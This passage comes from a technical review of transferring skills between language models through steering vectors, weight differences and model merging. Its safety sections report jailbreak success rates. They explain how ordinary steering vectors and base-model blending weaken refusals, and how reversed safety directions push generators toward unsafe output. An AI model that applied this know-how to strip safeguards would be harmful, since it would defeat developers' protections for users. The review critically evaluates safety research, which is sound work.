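UNLOCK, which Balasubramanian and colleagues introduced in April 2026, applies the same idea to reasoning. It needs unlabelled questions and no training.

The method starts by extracting a direction from the contrast pair. For each question, it takes both versions' activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and averages the differences over n questions:

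v_S = (1/n) Σ [ h_with(q_i) − h_without(q_i) ]

It does this at every layer. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried replacing the average with the main axis along which the differences vary, but neither was clearly better.

The next step is to fit the map. The small model without the skill and the target read the same questions, and their activations fill two tables, X_S and X_T, with one row per question. A full matrix between the two spaces would have millions of entries, far too many to fit reliably from a few hundred questions. UNLOCK therefore keeps only the k directions that account for most of the variation in each table, V_S and V_T. It then finds the k × k matrix W that minimises

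‖ X_S V_S W − X_T V_T ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. The mapped direction is

v_T = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v_S

The formula, read from right to left, expresses v_S in terms of the small model's k main directions, converts the result to the target's k main directions, and expands it to the target's full width. Any part of v_S outside the small model's k directions disappears.

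UNLOCK matches layers by relative depth. If the small model has 36 layers and the target has 40, the target's layer 20 receives the vector from the small model's layer 18.

During generation, UNLOCK scales each activation and the mapped direction to length one, adds α times the direction to the activation, and restores the activation's original length. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), so its length is 5 and it scales down to (0.6, 0.8). Adding the direction (1, 0) with α = 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.8), and restoring the length gives about (3.29, 3.76). The activation has turned by about four degrees, and its length is unchanged. With α = 0.1, a single layer can turn it by at most six degrees, but UNLOCK steers at every layer, so the effects add up.

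The user has to choose n, k, α and the way of averaging, and Balasubramanian and colleagues searched for the best combination on held-out questions. The best values varied widely between models and tests. One model answered English questions in Chinese when k was too high, and wrote only fragments of reasoning when k and n were very low.

### Eliciting step-by-step reasoning

In the first experiment, the "pair" was a single model given two prompts. One prompt asked for the answer directly, and the other added "Let's think step by step." The target received only the direct prompt, plus the mapped difference. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Qwen1.5-14B answered 180 metres without steering, but with steering it worked through all the multiplication steps and answered 540.

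The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The last column gives the accuracy of the post-trained version of the target model, which was also asked to show its steps.

| Target (source of the direction) | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Asked for steps | Post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-14B (7B) | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B) | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 58.1 |
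| OLMo 2 7B (1B) | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B (13B) | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2B) | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B (9B) | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 60.3 |

Steering raised Qwen1.5-14B's score by 58 points, but asking the model for steps did slightly better. On the harder MATH problems, steering had a small advantage, at 31.2% against 26.8%. But anyone who can steer the target can also prompt it, or compute a direction from the target itself, so this experiment is more useful as a test of the hypothesis than as a way to improve a model.

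The two Gemma models are the most informative. Gemma 2 2B gained little from steering or from being asked to reason step by step, yet its direction raised Gemma 2 9B from 3.0% to 60.1%. The small model can't have supplied a skill it barely had. But its activations differed between the two prompts, and that difference was enough to trigger step-by-step reasoning in the larger model, which was already capable of it.

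Balasubramanian and colleagues report that directions usually help more when transferred from a small model to a large one than the reverse, and suggest that a large model contains most of the small one's mechanisms plus others. The sizes of the gains are weak evidence for this, because large models also benefit more from being asked to work step by step. OLMo 2 7B allows a fairer comparison, since it received directions from both a smaller and a larger model. The smaller model's direction worked much better on GSM8K, but the difference was at most one point on the other two tests.

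### Borrowing post-training in mathematics

The second experiment resembles the earlier cases more closely because the skill came from post-training. The contrast pair was Qwen3-4B-Base and its post-trained version, and the target was Qwen3-14B-Base. Balasubramanian and colleagues asked every model to show its steps. They computed the direction from one set of mathematics problems and tested the target on four other sets.

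| % correct | AGIEval Math | DeepMind Math | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B base | 52.3 | 71.3 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| 4B post-trained | 75.6 | 88.4 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 58.8 |
| 14B base | 61.1 | 78.8 | 34.7 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| 14B base, steered | 71.3 | 82.4 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 57.3 |
| 14B post-trained | 67.8 | 80.1 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 53.4 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues emphasise that the steered model beat the post-trained 14B on AGIEval Math. But the post-trained 4B, which supplied the direction, did better still. Someone who already had that small model could have used it alone and got a higher average with much less compute. Proxy-tuning had the same problem with code.

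It is also odd that the post-trained 14B did worse than the post-trained 4B, and worse than its own base model on Minerva Math. Balasubramanian and colleagues left out the chat templates, the markers placed around a user's message during post-training, and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens. Either choice may have lowered the post-trained models' scores, so the steered model probably did not really surpass post-training.

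The average gain over the 14B base model is still 6.4 points, but it depends on the data used to estimate the direction and the map. Estimating them from a few problems of the same kind as the test raised the AGIEval Math score only to 64.1%.

In tests with other models, much of the skill did not transfer. Balasubramanian and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with a direction taken from a pair of models, one of which was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics. That specialist scored 80.7% on AGIEval Math, but steering raised Qwen2.5-14B's score only from 52.2% to 58.0%. Gemma 3 12B, steered with a direction from the 4B model, rose from 33.1% to 33.7%, while the post-trained 12B model scored 76.7%.

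The steered models' answers began in fewer ways, often with "To solve the" or "Step 1", and repeated themselves less. This fits the finding that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's reply can bring it close to its reinforcement-trained version. A correct answer didn't always reflect better reasoning. Asked for the fourth root of 1,134,508,901 to the nearest integer, the unsteered model narrowed it down by trial and settled on 183. The steered model wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave the root as 183.57. It rounded this to 184, which is correct because the true value is about 183.53.

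### Testing the Master Key Hypothesis

From these results, Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that a capability is a direction in a model's activations, that a few dimensions are enough to capture the direction's effect, and that a linear map can carry the direction from one model to another. If all three claims are true, adding the mapped direction to a second model should produce the capability in that model, provided the model has the means to support it.

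I would take the claim that a capability is a direction only in a weak sense.

UNLOCK uses the same vector for every problem, so the vector can't contain the steps of any particular solution. It can only make the target model more likely to use methods already in its weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare UNLOCK to prompting. On that reading, the vector gives the target access to a capability but doesn't supply it.

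Evidence is mixed on whether a few dimensions are enough. The differences within a contrast pair varied along only about 4 to 12 effective dimensions, out of more than 1,000, and the map became less accurate once k passed about 128. But the best k for step-by-step reasoning ranged from 1 to 1,024. The low number of dimensions may also be partly due to the test, since using the same two prompts on similar questions is likely to produce similar differences.

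The linear map has the best support, at least within a model family. Preliminary experiments between families also showed gains in step-by-step reasoning. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the target model, but does not show that the two models represent the concept identically.

The condition that the target model must be able to support the capability matters most in deciding whether UNLOCK transfers capabilities or elicits them. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK can bring out a dormant ability but can't create a new one. The Gemma results fit this conclusion, as do those of Venhoff and colleagues, whose steering vectors recovered much more of the gains from reinforcement learning than of the gains from distillation.

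The reasoning may be circular, however. Balasubramanian and colleagues define an absent ability as one that only training can supply, so steering could never transfer it, whatever the experiments found.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also offer a definition that doesn't depend on steering. A capability is "atomic" if post-training barely improves it, which suggests that the base model already has it, and "non-atomic" if post-training improves it a lot. This avoids the circularity but predicts the results poorly. Mathematical reasoning in Qwen3 is non-atomic but still partly transferred, while step-by-step reasoning, supposedly a simple ability, was hard to transfer fully in Gemma 2. They call their definitions "functionally incomplete" and suggest basing them on how well a capability can be isolated in the activations. That could make the definitions circular again unless someone measures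 isolation separately from transfer. A cleaner test would be to sample the base model many times on each problem, then check whether the steered model solves any that the base model never got right.

### Moving a safety direction between models

Refusal is a natural candidate for this kind of transfer, because many chat models already have a direction in their activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, computed this direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They then strengthened refusals by editing the weight matrices that write to the activations, so that their output shifts towards this direction. The edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

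They also exchanged directions between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, whose activations have the same length. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on three jailbreak tests.

| Model and test | Unedited | Own direction | Other model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 14B, HarmBench | 7.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
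| 32B, DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| 32B, HarmBench | 18.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| 32B, WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

The 14B model did at least as well with the 32B model's direction as with its own, while the 32B model did somewhat worse with the 14B model's direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. Scores on general tests fell by at most 2.2 points.

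That is possible, but the result is puzzling because the experiment used no map between the two models' activations. Even if both lists of activations have the same length, the 500th number in one model need not mean the same thing as the 500th in the other. The experiment also lacks a random direction as a control, which would show whether the edit itself makes a model more cautious.

Another of their experiments is relevant to abilities that a model lacks. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied the method to Dolphin models, which developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. One 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused 50.0% of harmful requests. When they computed its direction in the ordinary way, refusals fell to 33.6%. When they computed the direction while the model was instructed to refuse, then removed the instruction, refusals rose to 86.0%. As the Master Key Hypothesis would predict,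 the model had to show the behaviour before they could compute a usable direction from its activations.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, did use a map and a random control. They moved safety directions from language models into image generators, where they steered the activations of the text encoder, the part that turns the user's prompt into activations that guide the picture. The direction came from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. They fitted the map on 27,000 harmless texts, so adapting a new generator required no unsafe material. *PRISM* (2026) takes the same precaution when moving directions from smaller to larger models that use software tools.

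Each cell below gives the percentage of unsafe images, followed by FID, which measures how much the images for harmless prompts differ from reference images. Lower is better for both.

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 / 29.2 | 38.4 / 31.5 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| The generator's own | 8.5 / 35.3 | 16.3 / 34.6 | 9.1 / 42.1 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B, rotation | 3.8 / 34.4 | 8.7 / 43.1 | 0.2 / 73.5 |
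| From Llama 3.1 8B, least squares | 11.0 / 35.5 | 17.1 / 33.9 | 10.5 / 42.2 |
| Random | 28.1 / 31.8 | 22.2 / 42.1 | 17.1 / 45.8 |

The rotation, a map that preserves lengths and angles, gave the lowest rates of unsafe images, but on Z-Image-Turbo it did so by badly damaging the pictures. The random direction also removed much of the unsafe content from two of the generators, so some of the apparent safety there comes from distorting the prompt. The least-squares map is the more convincing success because it nearly matched each generator's own direction, with about the same image quality, and beat the random direction on safety in all three generators.

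When Poppi and colleagues raised the strength of a transferred safety direction in a video generator from −3 to 5, the share of unsafe videos fell from about 75% to 7%. Negative strengths push the generator towards unsafe content, so the direction, like the DExperts pair, can be used to make a model either safer or less safe.

### Harmless steering and jailbreaks

A steering vector can also affect safety unintentionally. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might use for ordinary reasons. One made models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made them write in JSON, a standard data format. Both vectors came from harmless examples only. The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak technique.

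| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, steered to comply | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful requests answered, unsteered | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, steered to write JSON | 11.5% | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Harmful requests answered, steered to comply | 16.0% | 38.5% | 25.5% |

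For Llama 3, steering away the last 2% of mistaken refusals would also have made the model answer more than a third of harmful requests. Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 77.0% to 94.2% when the model was steered to comply.

The JSON result is surprising, unlike the finding that a vector against refusing weakens refusals. Xiong and colleagues explain it by the first few tokens of the answer, which usually determine whether a safety-trained model refuses or helps. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most at those tokens. A reply that has to start with a bracket can't easily begin with an apology, and once the model has started to answer, it tends to continue.

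The activations also changed. Suppose a model refuses when the score w · h is high enough, where w is the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding αv to h changes the score by α(w · v), so any vector that points even partly away from w makes refusal less likely. In a two-dimensional projection, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector, though such projections distort distances and the figure is rough.

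This explanation suggests repairing the steering vector by removing the part that lies along the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that doing so helped but did not fully restore safety. It also found that steering made models refuse harmless requests more often, and that steering's effects on jailbreak success grew with model size, which matters for any method that applies vectors to larger models.

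UNLOCK changes how answers begin, so it could plausibly have the same side effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues steered only base models, which have no safety training to lose, and tested only reasoning. Xiong and colleagues had some early success in reducing the side effect by mixing harmful requests into the data used to compute the vector. They advise developers to test the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. UNLOCK's best settings differ by model and task, so following this advice would mean a new safety test for almost every use.

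## Fine-tuning transfer and model merging

A weight difference is added to a model only once, whereas a steering vector is added to the activations every time the model runs. Adding weight differences works mainly between models of the same size, so researchers have mostly used it to move a skill from one version of a model to the next, or to combine several models fine-tuned from the same base model.

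### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, set out the basic operations. They subtract a pretrained model's weights from the weights of the same model after fine-tuning, and call the result a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

They then add it to a model with weights θ, multiplied by a strength λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Training on mathematics changes them to 1.4 and 2.0, so the weight difference is (+0.4, 0). Training another copy on code changes them to 1.0 and 2.3, a difference of (0, +0.3). Adding both differences to the base gives 1.4 and 2.3, which keeps both changes in full. Averaging the two trained models gives 1.2 and 2.15, which keeps half of each. Subtracting the mathematics difference from the base gives 0.6 and 2.0, which moves the weights in the opposite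 direction from the mathematics training.

Real networks are nearly this tidy in some cases. Ilharco and colleagues found that differences for unrelated tasks are usually close to orthogonal, so adding one barely moves the model along the direction of another. When they added the differences for two image-recognition tasks to one model, it kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. When they added the differences for all eight tasks, it kept 91.2%.

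"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tests subtraction. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments made 57% of its output toxic. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model cut the original's toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments lowered its toxic output less, to 1.8%. Similarly, in DExperts, which combines logits instead of weights, subtracting a toxic model's logits reduced toxicity more than adding a non-toxic model's.

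### Why the models need a common ancestor

Adding weights one by one requires two models of exactly the same shape, since every number in the difference needs a counterpart. But the same shape isn't enough. Song and Zheng explain that the units within a layer can swap places without affecting the output, provided their connections move with them. Two models trained separately will almost certainly have arranged their units differently. If the first unit responds to French and the second to code in one model, and the other way round in the other, averaging produces two units that each respond half to French and half to code, so the merged model can no longer distinguish French from code.

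Fine-tuning from the same pretrained model avoids this problem, because it moves the weights only slightly and leaves each unit with roughly the job it had. Song and Zheng also give a bound on the damage from averaging two trained models:

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (c/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here c is an upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving this distance cuts the worst case to a quarter.

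A related condition is linear connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between their weights, so that for every α between 0 and 1,

loss((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≤ max(loss(θ₁), loss(θ₂)) + ε

for some small ε. If the loss rises sharply partway along, a mixture of the two models will be worse than either.

### Moving post-training to the next version

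Developers release new base models often, and each one normally needs its own post-training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to skip that step by reusing the weight difference from another version:

new tuned model ≈ new base + (old tuned model − old base)

Like proxy-tuning, this method assumes that training would have changed the new model much as it changed the old one, but it applies that assumption to the weights. The tests used Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, and covered arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), school science (ARC), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

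| % correct | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 79.2 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| 3.0 post-trained | 81.1 | 28.8 | 82.4 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 post-trained | 86.5 | 50.3 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

After one addition, a model that had mostly failed to follow instructions followed them slightly better than Meta's own version did. It also beat Meta's version by 1.3 points on GPQA, but scored 20 points lower on MATH. It did worse on MMLU than the base model it started from.

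The third row explains most of this. Apart from IFEval, the combination scores within about 1.3 points of the old post-trained model, which anyone could already download. Llama 3.0's post-training had taught less mathematics than 3.1's and had slightly lowered MMLU, and the weight difference carried over both effects. In the other direction, Llama 3.0 with the 3.1 difference scored 44.7% on MATH, compared with 28.8% for Meta's own post-trained 3.0. The two base models were nearly equal here, so the post-training determined the result.

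*Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, found much the same at 70 billion parameters. It reported that Llama 3.1 with the weight difference from 3.0 added reached about 95% of the official 3.1 model's performance. But the old post-trained 3.0 model did just as well, averaging 76.2 over the study's twelve tests, against 75.9 for the combination and 80.1 for the official 3.1 model. The weight difference kept almost all of its effect when moved to the newer model, but the move didn't produce a better model than the old one.

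Transfer is more useful when nobody has trained the skill into the new version. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained Llama 3.0 on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then added each resulting change in weights to the post-trained Llama 3.1. They tested the results on a translated version of MMLU.

| % correct | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0, fine-tuned on the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
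| 3.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| 3.1 + language difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

In Turkish, the combined model scored 15.5 points higher than Llama 3.1 but only matched the older fine-tuned model. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 had already improved on the older base model by more than the fine-tuning did. Malagasy was the only language in which the combined model beat both models it came from, scoring 1.5 points higher than the better one.

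### How close the versions have to be

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. Three came from the main stage, on general web text, and two from a shorter second stage with more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting weight difference to each of the other four. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with one column for each checkpoint that received a difference.

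| Difference taken from | Stage 1, early | Stage 1, middle | Stage 1, end | Stage 2, middle | Stage 2, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, early | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, middle | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, end | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, middle | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, end | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
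| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transfer between the two late checkpoints scored slightly higher than direct training in one direction (77.1% against 75.5%) and slightly lower in the other (72.9% against 75.7%). Transfer between distant checkpoints could greatly reduce accuracy. Applying the early checkpoint's difference to the final model cut its accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%, even though that difference came from training on the skill being tested.

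Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two model versions are close and linearly connected. The scores fit this conclusion, but they infer the linear connection from those scores rather than from the loss along the line between the checkpoints.

Linear connectivity also can't be the whole explanation, because it holds equally in both directions between two checkpoints. Transferring the fine-tuning difference from the end of stage 1 to the middle of stage 2 raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while the reverse transfer lowered it by 1.8 points. Between those two checkpoints, pretraining had raised accuracy from 24.4% to 64.5%. The asymmetry likely arose because fine-tuning on the later checkpoint drew on mathematics that the earlier one had never learned.

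Another of their experiments supports this. They added the weight difference from the finished OLMo 2's full post-training to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1. The checkpoint's IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, close to the official model's 75.6%, but its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, compared with the official model's 85.3%. Adding the same difference to a checkpoint that still scored no better than chance on general knowledge did not help. As with UNLOCK, the method seems to transfer a way of answering much more easily than the ability to work out the answer.

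Even a poor transfer can be a good starting point for training. The final checkpoint with the early difference added scored 19.6% before further fine-tuning and 78.6% after it, compared with 75.5% for the same checkpoint fine-tuned without the difference. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, since the transferred difference already contains an earlier round of training.

### When the architecture changes

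Successive model releases aren't always as similar as Llama 3.0 and 3.1. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied small personal add-ons, trained with LoRA on a phone to predict how its owner would tag films. When Alibaba updated Qwen3-4B without changing its architecture, the old add-on still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and got worse for 18 of 19 users. The next generation, Qwen3.5, has fewer layers, replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with a different kind, and expands the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old add-on can't be loaded. Chen and colleagues therefore went back to distillation, using the old personalised model as the teacher, and kept the previous accuracy on the new generation.

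Other researchers are trying to translate weight differences instead. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to estimate which direction each of the new model's weights should move, and keeps only the parts of the old weight difference that match those directions. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) transfers weight differences between models of different widths by rotating one model's activations to match the other's, much as UNLOCK maps its steering vectors. This could eventually make it possible to transfer weight differences from small models to large ones. But Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), who propose their own method in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, note that existing methods still fall well short of fine-tuning the new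 model directly.

### Several specialists in one model

Fine-tuning transfer takes the weight changes from fine-tuning one base model and adds them to a different base model. When specialists are merged, the weight changes from several fine-tuned models are added to the base model they share. Merging therefore avoids the problem of distance between base models, but the skills can interfere with each other.

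Take the two-weight model again, this time with training that pulls the second weight in opposite directions:

| | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Change from mathematics training | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Change from code training | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Base plus both changes | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Average of the two trained models | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| TIES, keeping the larger half of each difference | 1.0 | 2.5 |

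Adding or averaging the changes leaves the second weight at a value that suits neither skill. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Its method first trims each difference by setting all but the largest changes to zero, which removes both small changes to the first weight in the example. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total, which is positive for the second weight (0.5 against 0.3). Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, so the second weight keeps the mathematics model's full change of +0.5 and loses the code model's change.

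In practice, TIES usually keeps the largest 20% of each specialist's changes. Yadav and colleagues found that each specialist works about as well with only those changes. Trimming the rest removes many collisions between specialists.

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected change stays the same. With p = 0.5, the second weight's changes become +1.0 and −0.6 if they survive. The merged change is then +0.4, +1.0, −0.6 or zero, with equal probability. The average is +0.2, the same as plain addition. DARE therefore makes conflicts rare rather than resolving them at any one weight. With p = 0.9, both changes survive at the same weight only 1% of the time. Since each unit in a real network adds up thousands of weights, the random gains and losses should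 largely cancel.

DARE could remove 90% of fine-tuning's changes to the weights in most of the models tested without much harm, and 99% when the model had 70 billion parameters. But it failed on models after continued pretraining, where the changes reached about 0.03, compared with less than 0.002 for ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues take the small, redundant changes as evidence that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the model already has. That is reasonable, though a small change to the weights could still encode a new ability.

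Merged models generally perform worse than the specialists they replace. In Yadav and colleagues' tests with T5-Large, an older language model, separate specialists averaged 88.8%, and one model trained on all the tasks together averaged 88.1%. Simple averaging of weights gave 59.6%, task arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%. TIES recovered some of the performance lost to the conflicts but still scored 12 points below the specialists.

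### Restoring safety with a merge

Fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task, such as arithmetic, often unintentionally weakens its refusals. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) repairs this after training by mixing in a second model. It fine-tunes one copy of the chat model on the task and another on up to 2,500 safety examples, then compares the layers.

The comparison uses the weight difference V between the chat model and its base model, which stands for what safety training changed in each layer. If ΔW_task is the change that the task training made to a layer, the method computes

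ρ = cos(ΔW_task, C · ΔW_task), with C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

This measures how far the task's change points along the safety directions. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces the layer's change with a weighted average:

α · ΔW_task + (1 − α) · ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold stay as they are. The next table shows results for four chat models fine-tuned on GSM8K. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge marked unsafe, and the last two give accuracy on GSM8K. "Safety data added" is a simpler defence that mixes safety examples into the task training.

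| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Safety data added | SafeMERGE | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

The merge removed most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. Three of the four models ended up safer than before the fine-tuning, which isn't surprising, since one of the merged models had received extra safety training. Adding safety examples to the task training did nearly as well on some models, but it has to happen during training, while a merge can repair a finished model.

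The choice of layers was important. RESTA, an earlier method that subtracts an unsafe model's difference from every layer, left Qwen2.5 with 56.3% on GSM8K, barely above its 54.6% before fine-tuning. Choosing layers by how far they had moved, instead of by direction, cut Llama 3.1's accuracy to 42.1%. Plain weighted averaging was the most reliable way to combine the layers, while TIES gave inconsistent results.

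Later work helps explain why a partial merge can be enough. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) moved weight matrices from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training to see which ones transferred refusals. Most of the effect came from the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and little from the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. A well-chosen subset of the MLP weights balanced safety and usefulness better than all of them together, so refusal doesn't simply increase as more safety-trained weights are added.

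### Blending a model with its own base

Some merges give up safety training on purpose, or at least put it at risk. Post-training makes models overconfident, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tries to undo this by blending post-trained models with their base models. On a hard knowledge test, the average gap between Gemma 3 12B's confidence and its accuracy was 0.02 before post-training and 0.53 after. A half-and-half blend reduced the gap to 0.27. The blend was also more accurate (44.1%) than the base model (42.4%) and the post-trained model (39.8%).

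They then checked how the blending affected safety in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a hazardous-knowledge test on which lower scores are safer.

| Share of the post-trained model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
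| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (post-trained model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed, which makes sense if most of it comes from pretraining. Toxicity scores worsened abruptly, by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen after mixing in just 10% of the base model.

Hu and colleagues argue that publishing a blend of the base model and the post-trained one adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, which has had no safety training. In their view, the base model sets a "Safety Floor", and the blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

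The paper's own table doesn't fully support this claim. All nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. On WMDP, 15 of the 18 blends scored higher than both parents, by up to 2.4 points over the better-scoring parent. These differences are small and could partly be noise, but they are in the opposite direction from what a floor would predict.

The word "inherently" is the weaker part of the argument. A blend's performance need not fall between that of its parents, and Hu and colleagues' main finding is that blends often beat both parents on accuracy. If a blend can exceed both parents in general knowledge, it can also do so in dangerous knowledge.

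A base model rarely refuses harmful requests, but it is also bad at following instructions, which makes it less useful to someone with bad intentions. The half-and-half Gemma blend had the same toxicity score as the base model, but it followed instructions 47.5% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the base model, and solved 43.0% of the hardest MATH problems, compared with 16.3%. A blend could therefore refuse as rarely as the base model while keeping much of the post-trained model's competence. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures how well a model helps with a harmful request.

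The floor argument is stronger as a claim about marginal risk, since the post-trained models are also public and people can already weaken them in other ways. It is weak when a company replaces its post-trained model with a blend, because its users lose the protection they had. Hu and colleagues do warn developers to test any blend thoroughly before using it.

### Whether merged models keep refusing

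*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merged pairs of ordinary chat models as a baseline and found that merging barely changed how safe they were, measured by harmful answers to 520 requests. With Llama 2, the parents gave harmful answers 3.1% and 8.1% of the time and the merged model 1.9%. With Llama 3, the figures were 1.0% and 1.9% for the parents and 3.1% for the merged model. With Mistral, they were 25.0% and 21.9% for the parents and 24.0% for the merged model.

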